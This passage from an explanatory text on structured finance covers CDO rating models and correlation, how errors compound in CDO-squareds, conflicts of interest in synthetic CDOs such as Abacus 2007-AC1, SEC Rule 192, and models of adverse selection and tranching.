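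A short record also tends to make estimates of *p* too low. With *p* at 5% and *r* at 20%, only about 3.3% of loans default in a typical period. The average is 5% because far more loans default in rare bad periods. An analyst who has seen only ordinary periods will probably underestimate both the average and the clustering.

Large-scale subprime lending was new, and the United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression. According to Coval and colleagues, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch in March 2007 what drove its mortgage model. Fitch answered that the model relied on credit scores and on house prices that kept rising by a few percent a year. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% a year, in which case the damage might reach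 bonds rated AA or AAA.

Moody's later doubled or tripled its correlations, according to the Commission. In the worked example, raising *r* from 20% to between 40% and 60% increases the risk from 1.2% to between 4.1% and 6.1%.

### Adjustments outside the model

The agencies did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three big agencies, which they do not name, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Some were backed by corporate debt and others by mortgage bonds. They built a basic copula simulation, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's, so the agency's model seems to have been fairly conventional.

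On average, the agency's model would have allowed 63.4% of a CDO to be rated AAA, but the actual figure was 75.5%. The gap was widest in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

Agencies said that they also considered the manager's record, insurance and back-up credit lines, which their models left out. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the gap. They could not rule out some good reason missing from their data, but deals with large adjustments were more likely to be downgraded than the others, even after they allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If analysts had been using sound judgment, those deals should have held up at least as well as the others.

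They also checked the maximum risk the agency had allowed for each grade. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated notes met only the agency's published standard for AA. After correcting for this and for the adjustments, they estimated that the average AAA tranche should have been rated BBB.

Competition between rating agencies may explain part of this. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that S&P and Moody's often disagreed about default correlations and even about the quality of the assets, yet their AAA tranches were typically the same size. An agency adjusted its results upward when its rival had made more lenient assumptions.

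### How AAA tranches fared, and whether the inputs were to blame

By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's CDO data were still AAA. Another 31.2% had fallen to CC, close to default, and 3.9% were in default. The results varied widely depending on what the CDOs held.

| What the CDO held | Average addition to the model's AAA share (percentage points) | AAA tranches with a downgrade by mid-2009 |
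|---|---|---|
| Corporate and other bonds | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Loans | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed bonds, mostly mortgage bonds | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 14.7 | 63.0% |

A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, not a loss, and agencies were still reviewing the loan CDOs in 2009. But market prices for mortgage bonds had also collapsed. Coval and colleagues report that an index of BBB-rated subprime bonds from early 2007 had fallen to about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008.

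Witt defends Moody's by arguing that its CDO models did not become more lenient, but that the mortgages got worse and Moody's, like almost everyone else, failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Moody's chief executive said in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the agency had steadily raised its loss forecasts for subprime pools between 2003 and 2006 and required more protection for each rating.

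CDOs of mortgage bonds received the smallest adjustments and did worst, so the adjustments cannot explain why they did so much worse than CDOs of corporate debt. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009) studied 735 CDOs of asset-backed bonds and found that the type and age of their assets best explained how they performed. The formula can also give a high chance of loss if the inputs are pessimistic. With *p* at 30% and *r* still at 20%, the tranche in the worked example has a 59% chance of losing money.

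The defence is weaker as an explanation of how the agencies chose their inputs. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the department that rated new deals at one agency with the department that monitored them afterwards. The department rating new deals made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. Neither changes in the pools nor the time between the two reports explained the difference. If the whole agency had been ignorant of the risk, both departments should have made similar mistakes. The agency also made the adjustments after running the model, so they were not inputs. These findings may not apply equally to Moody's, whose CDO ratings, Witt says, closely followed its published method.

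Witt had doubts about the copula. Its bell curve assigns very low probabilities to extreme events, and he worried that this would make CDOs look too safe, especially those made up of highly rated bonds. He had designed an alternative that kept the diversity score while accounting for correlation directly, but his superiors chose the copula.

Even an honest analyst with a sound model would have had to allow for uncertainty about *p* and *r*. Suppose he thinks *p* is equally likely to be 2.5% or 7.5%. His average estimate of *p* is still 5%, but the tranche's risk is 0.15% in one case and 3.5% in the other. The average risk is 1.8%, compared with 1.2% if he knew *p* was 5%. Uncertainty about the inputs is itself a reason to give a lower rating. Coval and colleagues recommended that the agencies build this uncertainty into their ratings, and acknowledged that far fewer bonds would then qualify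 as AAA.

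## Tracing a CDO-squared back to its loans

An analyst who is unsure how many loans will default can still be fairly confident about the top tranche of an ordinary mortgage deal, because its cushion would still cover the losses if the estimate were moderately wrong. A CDO-squared leaves much less room for error, because a mistake about the loans carries through three rounds of slicing (the mortgage deals, the CDOs and the CDO-squared itself).

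### What a full look-through involves

Tracing a security to the assets underneath it is called a look-through. The analyst starts with the list of CDO tranches in the CDO-squared's pool. For each tranche, he needs the list of assets held by the CDO that issued it, and for each mortgage bond on that list, the records of the loans behind it. Bonds carry identification numbers, so he can spot the same bond in several CDOs and combine the entries.

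The analyst then works back up from the loans to the CDO-squared. He chooses a scenario for house prices and interest rates, and estimates which loans default and how much lenders recover. He runs each mortgage deal's waterfall to find out what its bonds pay, puts those payments through the waterfalls of the inner CDOs, and finally runs the waterfall of the CDO-squared. Within a scenario, a loan that defaults must be treated as defaulted everywhere it appears. He repeats the calculation for many scenarios.

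CDOs' holdings very often overlapped. Cordell and colleagues found that CDOs held or referred to 5,496 subprime bonds rated BBB a total of 36,901 times, or nearly seven times each. A CDO usually bought only part of a bond, and any number of credit default swaps could refer to the same one. In this way, $64 billion of BBB bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets. Between 58% and 74% by value of the CDO tranches rated from BBB to AA also went into other CDOs.

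Managers of these CDOs could generally replace assets for up to five years, so a look-through done on the day of purchase might soon be out of date.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

If two independent loans each default with probability *p*, the senior claim on the pair fails with probability *p*². A new senior claim on a pool of two such claims, from separate pairs of loans, fails only if both fail, which has probability *p*⁴.

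| Assumption | Each loan | First-layer senior claim | Second-layer senior claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 10%, loans independent | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| *p* = 20%, loans independent | 20% | 4% | 0.16% |
| *p* = 10%, all loans default together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Doubling *p* makes the first-layer claim four times as likely to fail and the second-layer claim 16 times as likely. A mistake about correlation can matter even more. If the loans all default together, the second-layer claim is a thousand times as likely to fail as the analyst estimated. If both first-layer claims depend on the same two loans, the second-layer claim fails 1% of the time, a hundred times the estimate of an analyst who missed the overlap.

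Larger pools can magnify small errors too. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) describes a pool of 100 independent loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a tranche that fails if ten or more of them default. The tranche fails 2.82% of the time. If a bank pools 100 of these tranches, each from a different set of loans, and creates a new tranche that fails if ten or more of them fail, the new tranche fails only about 0.05% of the time. But if the loans' true chance of default is 6%, the first tranche fails 7.8% of the time and the new one about 25% of the time, more than 400 times as often as at 5%.

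In *Find the Mistake*, Waldmann objected that the example assumes independent defaults, and argued that underestimating correlation mattered more in practice. He is probably right about the crisis, since all the loans depended on the same housing market. The example is still useful because it shows that an analyst could go badly wrong even if defaults were independent.

Coval and colleagues also concluded that slicing a pool amplifies errors about the underlying assets. In the one-factor model with *r* at 4%, which reproduces the 2.07% risk of their middle tranche, doubling each bond's chance of default raises that risk to about 27%. Someone who bought 100 of these tranches expecting about two to lose money should have expected about 27 to do so. If the pools were independent, a second-layer tranche backed by those 100 and able to withstand the failure of ten would go from almost completely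 safe to almost certain to lose money.

### Why thin tranches fail together

The BBB tranches that filled these CDOs often each amounted to only about 1% of the mortgage pool. *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages* (Hull, 2010) gives the example of SAIL, a 2006 deal with three BBB tranches. The lowest would be worthless once the pool lost 2.40%, the next at 3.25% and the highest at 4.35%. Cordell and colleagues report that forecasts of subprime losses in early 2007 mostly ranged from 3% to 5%. Surplus interest from borrowers could absorb some losses first, but a fairly ordinary forecast already put these tranches in danger.

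A corporate bond that defaults usually pays back part of what it owes, but a thin tranche tends to lose either nothing or everything because it covers only a narrow range of the pool's losses. If every pool also has the same default rate, all the BBB tranches survive or fail together. A CDO made from them then also loses nothing or everything, so its top tranche is no safer than its bottom one. Hull argues that in this extreme case every tranche of the CDO should have a BBB rating.

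Hull and White (2010), in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*, tested less extreme cases. They extended the copula model by splitting the common factor in two, with one part affecting every mortgage and the other affecting only the mortgages in a particular pool. If the correlation between loans in the same pool is *ρ*, the correlation between loans in different pools is *αρ*. Defaults in different pools are independent when *α* is 0, and all the pools have the same default rate when *α* is 1.

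Hull and White modeled a CDO that held 100 BBB tranches, each covering losses between 4% and 5% of its pool. In the simplest version, lenders recovered 75% on each default, so a tranche lost nothing until 16% of the loans in its pool defaulted and was worthless once 20% had. Hull and White then calculated how large a cushion the CDO's top tranche needed to keep its chance of loss below 0.1%, the historical five-year default rate of AAA bonds. The table shows the results when *ρ* is 10%.

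| *α* | Cushion needed if 5% of loans are expected to default | Cushion needed if 10% are expected to default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| 0.25 | 16.1% | 62.3% |
| 0.50 | 36.2% | 89.7% |
| 0.75 | 66.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 98.3% | 99.9% |

According to Cordell and colleagues, the junior AAA tranche in actual CDOs of BBB mortgage tranches had an average cushion of 25%. That would have been enough only if analysts expected few defaults and the pools were largely unrelated. Hull thinks *α* should have been close to 1 if the mortgage pools were already spread across the country, because combining them would add little further diversification. Cordell and colleagues say subprime deals were spread out this way because the rating agencies rewarded it.

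Hull and White were less critical of the AAA ratings on ordinary mortgage deals, which they called "not totally unreasonable". With *ρ* at 10% and expected defaults at 10%, a AAA rating required a cushion of 9.4% under the simplest model, while real deals typically had 15% to 25%. Under their harshest model, which made extreme events more likely and reduced recoveries in bad times, it required 37%. Whether the ratings on ordinary deals were justified therefore depends on the model used. For the CDOs, the required cushion was always at least 80% under the harshest model, and even under the mildest one the ratings were justified only with favourable assumptions.

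Singhania's *Pricing Default Risk in Mortgage Backed Securities* (2015) used a different kind of model, based on homeowners' decisions to default. It also found that senior bonds in the second layer were riskier than those in the first. Hull advised stopping at one layer, which European law later required in most cases. A bank that wants more diversification can put a wider mix of loans into the original pool.

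### Haldane's billion pages

In the 2009 speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated that an investor would have to read more than a billion pages to understand a CDO-squared fully. That figure, which the trade press repeated, for example in Risk.net's *BoE stability chief*, is wrong by a factor of about 300.

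In Haldane's example, a typical mortgage deal had a 200-page prospectus, and a typical CDO had a 300-page prospectus and held bonds from 150 mortgage deals. Reading everything behind one CDO meant reading 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages. A CDO-squared had its own 300-page prospectus and held tranches of 125 CDOs, so the total was 300 + 125 × 30,300, or about 3.8 million pages. Haldane instead got 1,125,000,300 pages, because the formula multiplied the pages of the mortgage prospectuses by the 300 pages of a CDO prospectus instead of adding them.

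Even 3.8 million pages is too high, because it counts the same prospectus each time its deal appears. The 125 CDOs would have 18,750 positions in mortgage bonds. If all of these were in subprime BBB bonds, they could cover at most 5,496 different bonds, the number that Cordell and colleagues found. If each deal had issued three BBB bonds, as SAIL did, there would be about 1,800 mortgage prospectuses to read, and the total would fall to about 400,000 pages.

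Haldane's count of the mortgages has the same weakness. He calculated that a CDO-squared could contain at most 93.75 million mortgages, and he acknowledges in a note to his table that this assumes no overlap. All the private mortgage bonds issued between 1998 and 2007 totaled $5.8 trillion. At the GSAMP deal's average of $223,000 a loan, only about 26 million loans backed the entire market.

Nobody would have needed to read all 400,000 pages closely, because lawyers reuse wording from deal to deal and analysts can buy the loan data and payment rules in electronic form. But at two minutes a page, reading them all would still take one person more than six years of full-time work, so Haldane was right that an investor could not do the job by reading prospectuses.

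### Modelling the waterfalls

Analysts used software for this, usually from Intex. Even a single mortgage deal needed software, because the payment rules depended on how the loans were performing. As Hull describes them, interest went to the tranches in order of seniority. For the first few years, all the principal went to the most senior tranche. After that, the tranches shared it in proportion to their size, unless losses or late payments passed a set limit, in which case it all went to the most senior tranche again.

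The timing of defaults mattered as well as their number. If most defaults came late, the junior tranches might already have received some of their money back, leaving a smaller cushion for the senior tranches. An analyst who knew only the total loss could not work out exactly what each bond would pay.

Cordell and colleagues had to do this tracing for a whole market. They first valued the CDOs that held no other CDOs, then used those values to price the CDOs that did. For mortgage bonds they used a commercial model of defaults and early repayments, and for many other assets they bought prices from data firms. They then ran the results through Intex's model of each CDO's waterfall.

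The records were good but incomplete. Ten of the 727 CDOs had no information on individual assets, and some trustees listed the same swap position twice. For 710 of the 23,197 securities still outstanding, the researchers had only a rating and sometimes the type of asset. Even so, their work shows that a well-equipped team could trace these deals.

Valuing these securities in 2006 would have been harder. Cordell and colleagues worked from data for March 2011, when 71% of the losses they estimated had already happened. They also assumed that each remaining CDO would sell its assets immediately, so they only had to divide the proceeds among the tranches. A buyer in 2006 had to predict years of defaults, repayments and interest rates, and a small error in any of them could grow as it passed through the layers.

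Skilled valuers disagreed even about simpler products. In *The Valuation of Complex Derivatives by Major Investment Firms* (1997), Antonio Bernardo and Bradford Cornell studied an auction of mortgage securities in which professional bidders offered widely different prices for the same security. Loss estimates for CDOs also rose as the crisis went on. In early 2008, a team of analysts led by Laurie Goodman expected the senior AAA tranches of 2006 and 2007 CDOs backed by BBB bonds to lose an average of 43%. Three years later, Cordell and colleagues put the figure above 70%, though much of that gap may come from the bad news in between.

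The banks' own losses are stronger evidence that expertise was not enough. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS arranged the worst-performing CDOs, after allowing for differences between deals, and often kept the top tranches themselves. Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on such holdings and UBS $21.8 billion. Cordell and colleagues take this as a sign that most dealers did not fully understand the risks. These banks had designed many of the deals and had the software and staff to trace them back to their loans.

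### Timberwolf

Goldman Sachs had a gloomier view of its own CDO-squareds by early 2007. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reproduces an exchange from February 26 of that year about two deals the bank was preparing, Timberwolf and Point Pleasant. Thomas Montag, a senior executive, asked how big and how dangerous they were. Daniel Sparks, the head of the mortgage department, answered that they totaled about $2 billion and were "the deals to worry about". Sparks wrote "Get out of everything" in his notes from a call on March 3.

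Goldman kept selling Timberwolf, and in March it sold a $300 million portion to hedge funds run by Bear Stearns. The journalist Ryan Chittum, citing a report based on unnamed sources, wrote that Goldman's mortgage desk began marking down Timberwolf securities within a week of that sale. The markdown does not prove that the sale price was wrong at the time, because the whole subprime market was falling. But Sparks had singled out the deal as a worry before the sale, and the buyers did not know that.

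Senate investigators found that Goldman had taken a substantial part of the short side of Timberwolf, so it would gain if the securities lost value, and had not told potential investors. Tracing Timberwolf back to every underlying loan would not have revealed Goldman's position to a buyer.

### What the CDOs lost

Cordell and colleagues estimated that the 727 CDOs would eventually write off $420 billion, or 65% of the amount issued. Deals from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20% and 29%, while those from 2007 lost 84%. Seniority in the waterfall protected buyers less than they had expected.

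| Original rating of the tranche | Average write-down |
|---|---|
| Senior AAA | 55% |
| Junior AAA | 80% |
| Below AAA | More than 90% |

More than half of the junior AAA tranches lost everything. This is close to the outcome in Hull's extreme case, with tranches at different levels failing together because the bonds beneath them had failed together.

CDOs with extra layers also tended to have bigger losses. After controlling for the year of issue and other features, each additional dollar of other CDOs' tranches in a pool added about 32 cents to the write-down, compared with 16 cents for a dollar of subprime bonds. The 48 CDO-squareds did significantly worse than ordinary CDOs only when the calculation left out what each deal held. Their losses therefore seem to have come from the CDO tranches they bought, though this is hard to separate from an effect of the CDO-squared structure itself,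 since a CDO-squared is defined by holding those tranches.

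## Finding out who chose the assets in a synthetic CDO

When a synthetic CDO loses money, the party on the other side of its swaps collects it, whereas the money lost by an ordinary mortgage CDO has mostly gone to homebuyers who did not pay it back. The evaluator of a synthetic CDO therefore also has to find out whether the swap counterparty helped choose the bonds.

### How the deal works

The arranging bank draws up a reference list of bonds, with an amount for each. Suppose the list has 100 BBB mortgage bonds at $1 million each. A special-purpose company sells $100 million of notes to investors, in tranches of $5 million, $10 million and $85 million. It puts the investors' money into safe securities and, instead of buying the listed bonds, signs credit default swaps on them, usually with the bank.

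The bank, which pays the fee, is the protection buyer, and the CDO is the protection seller. The bank may keep this protection or pass it on to a client who wants to bet against the bonds.

The table assumes that the safe securities earn 5% a year, that the fee is 2%, and that bonds that default are worth nothing.

| $ million | Before any default | After ten bonds default |
|---|---|---|
| Safe securities the CDO holds | 100 | 90 |
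| Yearly interest on them | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Yearly fee from the protection buyer | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Yearly income for investors | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Total paid out to the protection buyer | 0 | 10 |

The ten defaults wipe out the junior tranche and half of the middle one. If they all come after three years, the protection buyer has paid $6 million in fees and collected $10 million. If no bond defaults, the investors keep the fees and get their $100 million back.

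In some deals the investor in the top tranche puts up no money at the start. He signs a swap, collects a fee and pays only if losses reach his tranche.

The party on the other side may be a bank that owns the listed bonds and wants insurance, in which case it loses on the bonds what it gains on the swaps. But a hedge fund that owns none of the bonds profits from every default, and if it also helps choose them, it can include the ones it thinks are worst. A buyer needs to know who proposed the bonds, who could reject them, and what each party would gain or lose overall if they defaulted.

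### One bond in many deals

Since any number of swaps can refer to one bond, investors can together lose several times what the bond is worth. Suppose five synthetic CDOs each have a $10 million swap on the same $10 million bond. If the bond becomes worthless, its owner loses $10 million and the CDOs' investors lose another $50 million, which goes to the protection buyers.

Cordell and colleagues found that CDOs had $140 billion of exposure to $64 billion of subprime BBB bonds. At least $76 billion of that exposure must have come from swaps, since CDOs could not have owned more of the bonds than existed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Goldman's synthetic CDOs referred to 3,408 mortgage securities, 610 of them twice and one in nine deals.

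The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, said in an April 2010 complaint against Goldman that synthetic CDOs had magnified the losses from the housing downturn. They did magnify investors' losses, but the swaps also produced equal gains for the protection buyers. The harm to the financial system depended on who bore the losses and whether the firms that had sold protection could pay.

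### Abacus 2007-AC1

The SEC's complaint was about a synthetic CDO called Abacus 2007-AC1. The hedge fund Paulson & Co. had begun betting against subprime mortgages in 2006. It picked more than 100 recent BBB bonds that it expected to get into trouble, favouring those with many adjustable-rate loans, borrowers with low credit scores, and homes in states such as Florida and Nevada where prices had risen quickly. It then asked Goldman to help it buy protection on them.

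According to the SEC, Goldman knew that the deal would be hard to sell if investors learned of Paulson's role. One likely buyer, the German bank IKB, had said it was no longer comfortable with CDOs without an independent manager. Goldman therefore brought in ACA Management, which had put together 22 CDOs, as "portfolio selection agent". Paulson and ACA agreed on the list of assets in seven weeks.

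| Date (2007) | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Goldman sends ACA a list of 123 bonds from Paulson |
| January 22 | ACA recommends 86 bonds, including 55 from Paulson's list |
| February 2 | After a meeting, ACA lists 82 bonds that both firms accept and 21 possible replacements |
| February 5 | Paulson strikes out eight of the bonds ACA had recommended |
| February 26 | The two firms agree on a final list of 90 |

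ACA exercised some judgment, since it left out 68 of Paulson's 123 bonds. It had previously bought 62 of the 123, so the list was fairly close to its own choices. But Paulson also influenced what ACA chose. An ACA employee asked a colleague whether Paulson had explained why it "kicked out all the Wells [Fargo] deals". Wells Fargo had a reputation as one of the better subprime lenders.

ACA misunderstood what Paulson stood to gain. After the first meeting, it told Goldman it did not know exactly how Paulson wanted to take part. Two days later, Goldman sent a deal summary that mentioned a "pre-committed first loss" on the bottom 9%. ACA took this to mean Paulson would buy the junior tranche, and its committee approved the deal on that understanding. A junior holder would have wanted sound bonds, so ACA had a reason to trust Paulson's suggestions. But Paulson was buying protection, and the SEC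 said Goldman never intended to sell such a tranche to anyone.

Investors received a 9-page term sheet, a 65-page presentation and a 178-page offering memorandum. All three said ACA had selected the bonds, and none mentioned Paulson. The presentation had 28 pages on ACA's business and methods and another seven on its staff. But an internal Goldman memo from March 2007 described the bank as "effectively working an order for Paulson".

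The deal closed on April 26, 2007. IKB bought $150 million of AAA notes, which paid about $1.5 million a year in interest above the benchmark rate. ACA's parent company, a bond insurer, took on the risk of the $909 million top tranche for about 0.5% a year, or $4.5 million. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO earned about 0.17% a year, or $1.5 million, for promising to pay Goldman if the insurer could not.

By the end of January 2008, rating agencies had downgraded 99% of the bonds. IKB lost nearly all its investment. The insurer, in severe financial trouble, had to unwind about $69 billion of swaps, which left ABN AMRO with the loss on the top tranche. In August 2008 Royal Bank of Scotland, one of ABN AMRO's new owners, paid Goldman $841 million to end the contract, more than 500 times the yearly fee. The SEC put investors' total losses at over $1 billion and Paulson's profit at about $1 billion. Paulson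 had paid Goldman roughly $15 million for arranging the deal.

Goldman agreed in July 2010 to pay $550 million, with $250 million going to investors and the rest to the US Treasury, according to the SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010). The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations but acknowledged that it was "a mistake" to say ACA selected the bonds without disclosing Paulson's role and interests. The SEC did not charge Paulson. In 2013 a jury found Fabrice Tourre, the Goldman employee mainly responsible for the deal, liable for fraud.

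### Squared and Class V Funding III

JPMorgan's Squared CDO 2007-1, a $1.1 billion deal that closed in May 2007, was harder to evaluate because most of its swaps referred to tranches of other CDOs. The investment firm GSC managed it. The SEC alleged that the hedge fund Magnetar helped choose the assets and that investors did not know it was betting against those assets. DS News, citing the SEC's complaint, reports that Magnetar had a $600 million bet against the deal and only $8.9 million invested in it. An investor who asked whether Magnetar had put its own money into Squared could truthfully have been told yes, even though its bet against the deal was 67 times as large.

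A JPMorgan employee wrote in an email that Magnetar wanted to do as many deals as possible "before everything completely falls apart". Within ten months the securities behind Squared had lost most or all of their value. JPMorgan settled in 2011 for $153.6 million. The SEC said $125.87 million of this would go to investors in the middle tranches. ProPublica's *Magnetar Deal Prompts SEC Settlement With JPMorgan Chase* notes that Magnetar often pushed for riskier assets in CDOs and bet against many of the same deals.

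Citigroup itself bet against investors in Class V Funding III, a $1 billion CDO from February 2007. The SEC alleged in 2011 that the bank had influenced the choice of the assets it bet against, about $500 million of them, while telling investors that an independent manager had made the selection. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million to settle without admitting or denying the allegations. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the settlement because he had no established facts to judge it by, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2014. In 2012 a jury had cleared the only Citigroup employee the SEC sued over the deal, the opposite of the result in the Abacus trial.

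### The banks' defence

In its public response, *SEC Complaint Against Goldman Sachs* (2010), Goldman called the allegations "completely unfounded" and described IKB and ACA as professional institutional investors. Goldman argued that such buyers knew a synthetic CDO always has someone taking the opposite position, and that they could judge the bonds for themselves.

Goldman sent IKB a preliminary list of the bonds in February 2007, more than two months before the deal closed. A buyer with the right software could have traced each bond to its loans. ACA had the expertise to do so and still accepted the list. Paulson's selection may have made little difference to the outcome, because 90 BBB bonds drawn at random from 2006 would probably have done very badly too.

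Investors learn much more from knowing that the protection buyer helped choose the bonds than from knowing that he is betting against them. If he had no say in the list, they can infer only that he is pessimistic about the market, but if he proposed the bonds, a bond's presence on the list is a reason to think it is worse than others with the same rating. An investor who knew of his role could demand a higher return, check the bonds more closely or refuse the deal. The SEC said IKB would not have invested had it known that the protection buyer helped choose the bonds.

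Goldman's sales material weakens the defence further. Naked Capitalism's *Leaked Goldman Presentation on Abacus Trade* (2010) argued that the space the presentation gives to ACA supports the view that buyers cared about the manager's quality and independence. Goldman also pointed out that it had lost money on the deal, but a bank can mislead its customers and still lose money. JPMorgan lost money on Squared as well. According to a press report that CityRealty summarised, it kept the top tranche, originally valued at $935 million, and lost almost all of it.

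Not all the buyers specialized in mortgage bonds. The investors in Squared included a faith-based nonprofit in Minneapolis, according to CNNMoney's *JPMorgan pays $153 million to settle mortgage case* (2011).

Buyers of these deals had the list of bonds, but many lacked the software and skill to analyse it. A Paulson employee wrote in January 2007 that ordinary investors had "neither the analytical tools nor the institutional framework" to act before the losses arrived. Better tools would have helped buyers judge the bonds but would not have revealed Paulson's interest. They could learn of that only if someone told them, and ACA came away with the wrong answer when it asked.

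### Rule 192

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform law after the crisis, required the SEC to ban this kind of conflict. The SEC proposed a rule in 2011 but did not finish it. It proposed a new version in January 2023 and adopted it that November as Rule 192.

The rule covers underwriters, placement agents (who find buyers for a security), initial purchasers, sponsors and some of their affiliates. They may not sell the security short (sell borrowed securities in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), buy a credit default swap on it, or make any substantially equivalent trade. The ban applies to trades that a reasonable investor would consider important. It starts when a firm agrees to take part in the deal and ends one year after the first sale closes. The SEC (2023) explained in its adopting release that a firm can break the rule even if it doesn't intend to harm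 investors and makes no profit.

A sponsor includes anyone with a contractual right to direct which assets go into the pool, even if they never use it. A selection agent in ACA's position would normally be a sponsor. The SEC had also proposed to cover anyone who directed the choice of assets without such a right, but it dropped this after investors objected that ordinary negotiations over a deal might make them sponsors. Third parties remain free to bet against the security, so a hedge fund in Paulson's position might escape the rule if it only suggested bonds and had no contractual right to choose them. The bank would still be covered as an underwriter and would need an exception to bet against the deal itself.

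The rule has three exceptions. A firm may hedge its own risks, so a bank can still use a synthetic security to pass on the risk of loans it holds. It may honour commitments to provide liquidity, such as a promise to buy the securities when holders need cash. It may also act as a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell. The law firm Chapman and Cutler warned that the compliance programmes required for hedging and market-making could be costly for smaller firms. The rule also exempts securities that a non-US issuer sells under the SEC's rules for offshore offerings.

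The rule applies to deals whose first sale closes on or after June 9, 2025. The LSTA, a trade association for the loan market, had joined a request for relief, complaining that the rule was unclear for synthetic deals. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Staff Greenlights Information Barriers as Alternative Approach to Rule 192 Compliance* (2025) explains that on May 16, 2025, SEC staff agreed not to recommend enforcement over some trades under the "substantially equivalent" part of the rule if a firm separates the employees working on the deal from those making the trades. The relief does not cover short sales of the security or credit default swaps on it. The text of the rule did not change, and the rule appears to remain in force in 2026.

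## Deciding how much checking is worth when the seller knows more

Even a buyer who knows who chose the assets has to decide how much to spend checking them. Suppose a full review of a mortgage deal would cost $300,000 and save its investors $1 million in losses. The review is worth doing for the investors as a group, but one who holds a tenth of the bonds would save only $100,000, so he waits for another investor to pay. Ashcraft and Schuermann describe this kind of free-riding among investors who could monitor the firm that collects the borrowers' payments.

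If nobody checks, buyers can protect themselves only by paying less, and a lower price affects which loans sellers are willing to part with.

### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to analyze what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his example, expressed here in dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so if buyers could see the quality, every car could be sold at a price that suited both sides.

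Suppose the price starts at $2,000. All the owners are willing to sell, and the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer. Buyers will therefore pay no more than $1,500. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them, which lowers the average value of the cars still for sale.

| Price | Share of cars still on sale | What the average one is worth to a buyer |
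|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100% | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | 75% | $1,125 |
| $1,125 | 56% | $844 |
| $844 | 42% | $633 |

At any price, the average car on sale is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so the price never settles and eventually nobody trades.

An arranger can do the same with mortgages, putting the bad loans into a pool and keeping the good ones or selling them elsewhere. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as ways to limit the problem. The rough equivalents in the mortgage market were the originator's promise to buy back defective loans, the investment bank's reputation and the credit rating. None was very dependable by 2007. New Century's buyback promises, for instance, lost most of their value when it went bankrupt.

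### Why pool loans and cut the pool into tranches

Another remedy is to create a security that is worth about the same whatever the insiders know. Gorton and Pennacchi (1990), in *Financial Intermediaries and Liquidity Creation*, showed how splitting an asset's cash flows can do this. Suppose a pool of loans will pay either $90 million or $110 million, and only insiders know which. At a price of $100 million, insiders will buy only if the pool will pay $110 million, so outsiders who need cash lose money by selling to them. If the pool instead issues debt that promises $90 million and leaves the rest to shareholders, the debt pays in full either way. Outsiders who need cash can then sell the debt without losing money to insiders.

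In Gorton and Pennacchi's model, uninformed investors set up this arrangement to protect themselves. DeMarzo (1997), in *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, asked whether a seller who can value the loans better than the buyers would also want it. The seller, say an investment bank, still prefers cash because it can use the money to buy more loans. A dollar that arrives later is worth a dollar to the buyers but only δ dollars to the bank. If δ is 0.9, the bank gains ten cents on every dollar's worth of loans it sells at a fair price.

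Buyers know that a bank with a bad loan is keener to sell all of it. They pay less per dollar of the loan when the bank offers a larger share, and the bank can show that a loan is good by keeping part of it. In equilibrium, a bank with a loan worth *x* sells the fraction

(*x*₀ / *x*)^(1/(1 − δ))

where *x*₀ is the lowest value the loan could have. With δ at 0.9, the exponent is 10. If loans can be worth anything from $95 to $105, the bank sells all of a $95 loan and gains $9.50. It sells only 37% of a $105 loan and gains $3.86.

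If the bank pools one loan of each kind, the pool is worth $200, but the buyers can't rule out that both loans are bad and the pool is worth only $190. The bank can sell only 60% of the pool, for a gain of $11.97, compared with $13.36 from selling the loans separately. DeMarzo calls this information destruction. The bank knew which loan was bad and could have sold all of it, but once the loans are pooled it has to sell the same fraction of both.

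Tranching can more than make up for this loss. The borrowers' individual luck, which the bank cannot foresee either, averages out in a large pool. Even if every loan were of the worst kind, the pool would pay very close to $95 a loan. The bank can therefore create a senior tranche that promises about that much. What the bank knows hardly affects the tranche's value, so buyers will buy all of it at full price.

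| How the bank sells a large number of loans, half worth $95 and half $105 | Average gain per loan |
|---|---|
| Separately | $6.68 |
| As one pool | $5.99 |
| As a senior tranche on the pool | Close to $9.50 |

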